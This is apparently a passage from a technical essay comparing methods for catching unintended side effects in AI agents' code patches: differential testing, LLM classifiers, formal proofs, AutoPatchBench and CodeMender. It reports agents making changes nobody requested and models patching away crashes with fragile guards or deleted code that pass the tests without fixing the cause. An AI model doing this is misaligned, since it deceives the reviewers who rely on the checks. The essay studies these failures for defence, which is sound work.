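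1. It finds the functions that the pull request changed. If one is internal, the tool follows its callers back to a public function that a test can call.
2. It gives a language model the diff and this information, and asks for tests that expose a difference.
3. It runs each test on both versions. A difference means that only one version raises an error, that they raise different kinds of error, or that their outputs differ. The tool runs each test again and discards those with unstable results.
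4. If some changed lines haven't run yet, it shows the model which ones and asks for more tests, until every changed line has run or a round brings no improvement.

The tool found a difference in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four projects. On the larger of the two datasets, it took an average of 16 minutes and cost about four cents per pull request. It found differences in 350 of that dataset's 439 pull requests, while an earlier tool, Testora, found them in 251. Most of the pull requests where neither tool found a difference made changes such as type annotations or refactoring, which shouldn't affect results.

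The tool skips pull requests that change more than three source files, which have the most room for collateral change. It can also miss damage further from the change. `parse_date` is public, so the generated tests would probably call it directly and show that `parse_date("")` now returns `None`. They might never call the key check, where that `None` means a key with a blank expiry date never expires. Somebody has to run the key check itself in both versions to find this problem.

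### Separating the requested change from the rest

A bug fix should change some behaviour, so a list of behavioural differences normally includes the fix itself. The list can also be long. On the larger dataset, Hu and colleagues' tool produced about 12 tests that showed a difference for each pull request where it found any, though many of those tests showed the same difference.

When a change should leave behaviour alone, reviewers don't need to separate intended differences from unintended ones. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six models simplify or speed up short Python programs. They then fuzzed each rewrite against the original, running both on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. They counted any mismatch as an error, because a refactoring shouldn't change results.

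Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of rewrites behaved differently from the original, even though the prompt told the models to return the code unchanged if they couldn't rewrite it safely. The datasets' tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites (22%). Simplifying code was about as risky as speeding it up. The best of the six models was GPT-4o, from 2024, so current models probably do better.

This gives reviewers another reason to want tidying in a separate patch. If an agent renames variables in one patch and fixes the bug in another, a tool can treat any difference in behavior after the first as a mistake. If one patch does both, somebody has to judge whether each difference is intended. The choice of inputs also matters, because Dristi and Dwyer generated only inputs that suited each program, and a fuzzer that gave `parse_date` only text would never detect the type guard.

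For patches that are meant to change behavior, *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) uses a language model to separate intended changes from unintended ones. Pradel's tool, Testora, gives the model an observed difference, along with the pull request's title, description and commit messages, and has it judge whether the developer intended the difference. In one case, a pull request to SciPy, a scientific computing library, was meant to let an entropy function accept more types of array, but it also changed the result for the same 14 numbers from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The model classed this change as unintended because nothing in the description suggested that the calculation should change. In another case, a result changed only in its last decimal places, and the model classed the change as intended because the developer had written that the patch would improve precision.

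Testora found 30 pull requests with unintended changes, of which 19 had introduced bugs and 11 had fixed a bug by accident. Its judgements are still unreliable. Only 58% of the differences it classified as unintended actually were, and it found 60% of the unintended differences. Hu and colleagues applied Testora's classifier to 70 pull requests in which only their tool had found a difference. It flagged seven, of which five were real regressions. They checked only those seven by hand, so it is unknown how many regressions the classifier missed.

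Testora relies on the pull request's description of what should change, but a coding agent may write that description itself. If the agent writes "also handle values that aren't text", the type guard matches the description, so the classifier may label it as intended even though the user never asked for it. A scope check should therefore compare each difference with the bug report instead. The agent's description still shows whether the agent disclosed the change.

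### Proving that nothing else changed

Regression verification goes beyond samples and tries to prove that two versions agree on every input. For a bug fix, the proof has to exempt the reported case, where the versions should differ. For `delivery_fee`, the statement to prove is

for every order x, if x ≠ 5000 cents, then new(x) = old(x)

with a separate check that new(5000) = 0.

A solver is a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions. Here it looks for a counterexample, which is an order other than 5000 cents whose fee has changed. For the agent's patch, it could return 4980. If the agent had written `cents >= 5000` instead, no counterexample would exist, because both versions charge 399 cents below the threshold and nothing above it. This would prove that the fee stays the same for every order other than 5000 cents.

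Most real functions are more complex than this. They loop an unpredictable number of times, read files or query databases, so a solver may run out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample.

A developer also has to define the exempt case precisely, which can be useful. If the developer exempts only the empty string, the proof for the `parse_date` fix fails, because the fix also changes the result for a string of three spaces. The developer then has to decide whether that change is acceptable. If the developer exempts too much, such as every input that used to raise an error, the proof will also succeed for a patch that adds the type guard.

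A proof about `parse_date` alone would also miss the hole in the key check, because that hole comes from blank dates, which the developer exempted. An attempt to prove that the key check gives the same answers as before would fail and reveal the problem. Comparing the old and new behavior of functions that depend on the edited one is therefore worthwhile, especially for functions that control access.

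### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Formal proofs used to take experts years, but language models can now write them. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs in its title.

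Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, trusted program checks each step and rejects the proof if it is invalid. People therefore don't have to read the proof, which nobody could do at 180 million lines, but they still have to check that the model proved the statement they care about.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 small test programs, which feed generated data into libraries, exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The proofs hold for every input under 64 MB, in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Fuzzing can't guarantee this because it tries only some of the inputs.

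These proofs would catch only a small part of the collateral change in a patch:

- They describe one version of a program and don't compare it with another, so the faulty `delivery_fee` would pass, because charging the wrong fee doesn't crash anything.
- They don't show that a program still does its job. Deleting a feature, as GenProg often did, is an easy way to stop it from crashing.
- They don't cover library code that none of the 239 test programs reaches.
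- They apply to particular compiled code, so a patched library needs a new or updated proof.

Many security holes don't cause crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs breaking the unstated rules for how a program should work rarely cause the failures automated tools look for. For example, every program that used Debian's weak encryption keys ran normally.

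A no-crash proof is most useful for the kind of bug it covers. If a developer fixes a memory error in a C library and Claude can prove the no-crash property again for the new version, the patch hasn't added another memory error that those test programs could trigger.

### How vulnerability patches lose their passes

Fixes for crashes found by fuzzing show how much a stricter check can change the verdict on a patch. Meta (2025) built AutoPatchBench from 136 such vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects and tried several models on the 113 simpler ones, where the cause lies in a single function. A patch goes through three checks:

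1. The program has to build, and the input that used to crash it must no longer do so.
2. The patched program has to survive ten minutes of fuzzing.
3. It has to behave like the developers' fixed version. A debugger pauses both programs after the patched function returns and compares their return values and variables.

The models produced a patch that passed the first check for about 60% of the bugs, but only 5% to 11% passed all three. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. Meta also had security experts help to compare Llama 4 Maverick's patches with the developers' fixes, which adds a final stage:

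| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 113 |
| Patches that build and stop the original crash | 73 |
| Patches that survive fuzzing | 44 |
| Patches that match the developers' fix in differential testing | 12 |
| Patches that people accept as correct | 5 |

Differential testing rejected 32 of the 44 patches that had survived fuzzing, and the human reviewers agreed with every rejection. But the reviewers also rejected seven of the 12 patches that passed, so in this small sample only the test's rejections were reliable. Gaps in the comparison help explain why bad patches passed. For instance, if both programs run out of time, Meta counts them as behaving alike.

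Some of the bad patches prevented the crash by removing or altering code, without fixing the cause. Meta saw this more often when it asked a model to retry in the same conversation.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and Meta's simple patch generator could edit only one function at a time, so the low pass rates don't describe current agents. But newer models have similar problems with hard cases. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complex vulnerabilities. Few of the patches closed every known attack route without wrongly changing the application's behaviour. Some added a fragile guard that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. The six vulnerabilities were chosen for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often ordinary fixes go wrong.

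AutoPatchBench's third check needs the developers' fix, which doesn't exist for a new bug. *SlicePatch* instead directs a fuzzer to compare the patched program with the original, and flags patches that block the attack but also change other responses.

Google DeepMind combines several of these checks in CodeMender, an agent that repairs vulnerabilities. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, list differential testing, fuzzing, static analysis and solvers among its tools. One model compares the old and new code for regressions, and a second checks whether both versions do the same thing. In one example, CodeMender was adding annotations that make a compiler insert memory checks when the second model detected that an edit had changed what a function did. The agent then corrected the edit.

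Google's researchers still reviewed every patch before submitting it to a project. In the first six months, they contributed 72 security fixes, some to projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. Popa and Flynn don't report how many patches the automatic checks rejected, or how many bad ones reached the human reviewers, so it's hard to tell how much each check contributes.

CodeMender now also repairs vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz finds in C and C++ projects. Kilian and Ingram (2026) report in *From Finding to Fixing: Reducing maintainer burden with automated patches* that each patch must compile, stop the crash and pass the functionality tests. During the beta phase, Google engineers also review the patches. In the commercial version, models judge whether existing functionality is intact and the customer's developers approve the patch, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases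 at machine speed*.

### Asking a model to review the work

Model reviewers would save a lot of human effort if they could tell good patches from bad ones. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether they can, using implementations from BOBA-Bench, their benchmark of 20-request chains. For each of ten models, they took 109 wrong implementations and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, with no indication of which model had written each one.

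The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four Claude models, both GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. For every reviewer, the rejection rate for wrong code was at most about 15 percentage points higher than for correct code.

In practice, most patches that reach a strict reviewer would be correct, which makes its rejections even less informative. If ten out of 100 patches are wrong and the reviewer rejects half of the correct ones, it rejects 45 correct patches and, at best, six or seven wrong ones.

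The test was harder than ordinary review in one respect, because the wrong implementations had been submitted as finished. Sun and colleagues' models did much better at finding flaws in their own code, but all that code was vulnerable, so the result doesn't show how often the models would have flagged safe code.

These results also raise doubts about the judges in CodeMender. Models may be better at deciding whether two versions do the same thing, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a request is complete, but Popa and Flynn give no error rate.

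### Why one failure message helps and harms

Cuadron and Gupta also tested external feedback. After each failed request, they told the agent that verification had failed, but not why, and gave it one chance to repair its work. The average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. The share of chains in which the agent broke a passing test also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model.

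Both can rise because completion depends only on the final code, while the regression figure includes breaks that the agent later repaired.

Cuadron and Gupta's only explanation for why the repairs break things is that the repair round is "blind to the work it mends". The agent has to guess what is wrong, and a wrong guess can lead it to edit code that already worked. The repairs also add 47 to 294 model calls per chain, so there are more edits that could break something.

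A more specific message works better. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 were told repeatedly only that verification had failed, the share of mistakes they repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59% over eight rounds. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of the bare message. Naming them should also give the agent less reason to edit working code. Differential testing can provide similar detail, for example by reporting that the fee for a $49.80 order has changed from $3.99 to nothing.

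False alarms do little harm if they are rare. In an experiment with two models, rejecting one in ten correct submissions at random reduced chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain. The strict model reviewers rejected about half of the correct work, so letting them send the failure messages would probably achieve little.

### Which check catches what

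The table compares the checks on four kinds of collateral change. It includes two checks from earlier stages of the work, reverting each unit of a patch and running static analysers before and after the patch. None of the checks covers actions outside the patch, such as deleting a server.

| Check | Code the fix doesn't need | Changed behaviour | Changes outside the request | Weakened security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
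| Existing tests | No | Only what they test | No | Rarely |
| Differential testing | No | Yes, for the inputs it tries | Lists differences but doesn't judge them | Only if an input exposes it |
| Comparing differences with the request | No | As above | Partly, with many errors | Only if an input exposes it |
| Regression verification | No | Yes, outside the exempt case | Yes, if they affect behaviour and the exempt case is precise | Yes, if it covers the affected code and the exempt case is safe |
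| No-crash proof | No | Only crashes | No | Mainly memory errors |
| Static analysis before and after | No | No | No | Known dangerous patterns |
| Reverting each unit | Yes, but also flags untested code that the fix needs | No | No | No |
| Model reviewer | About a third, in a self-audit | Unreliable | Not measured | Sometimes, with an unknown rate of false alarms |
| Human reviewer | Yes, if the patch is short enough to read | What the reviewer notices | Yes, if the reviewer knows the request | Sometimes |
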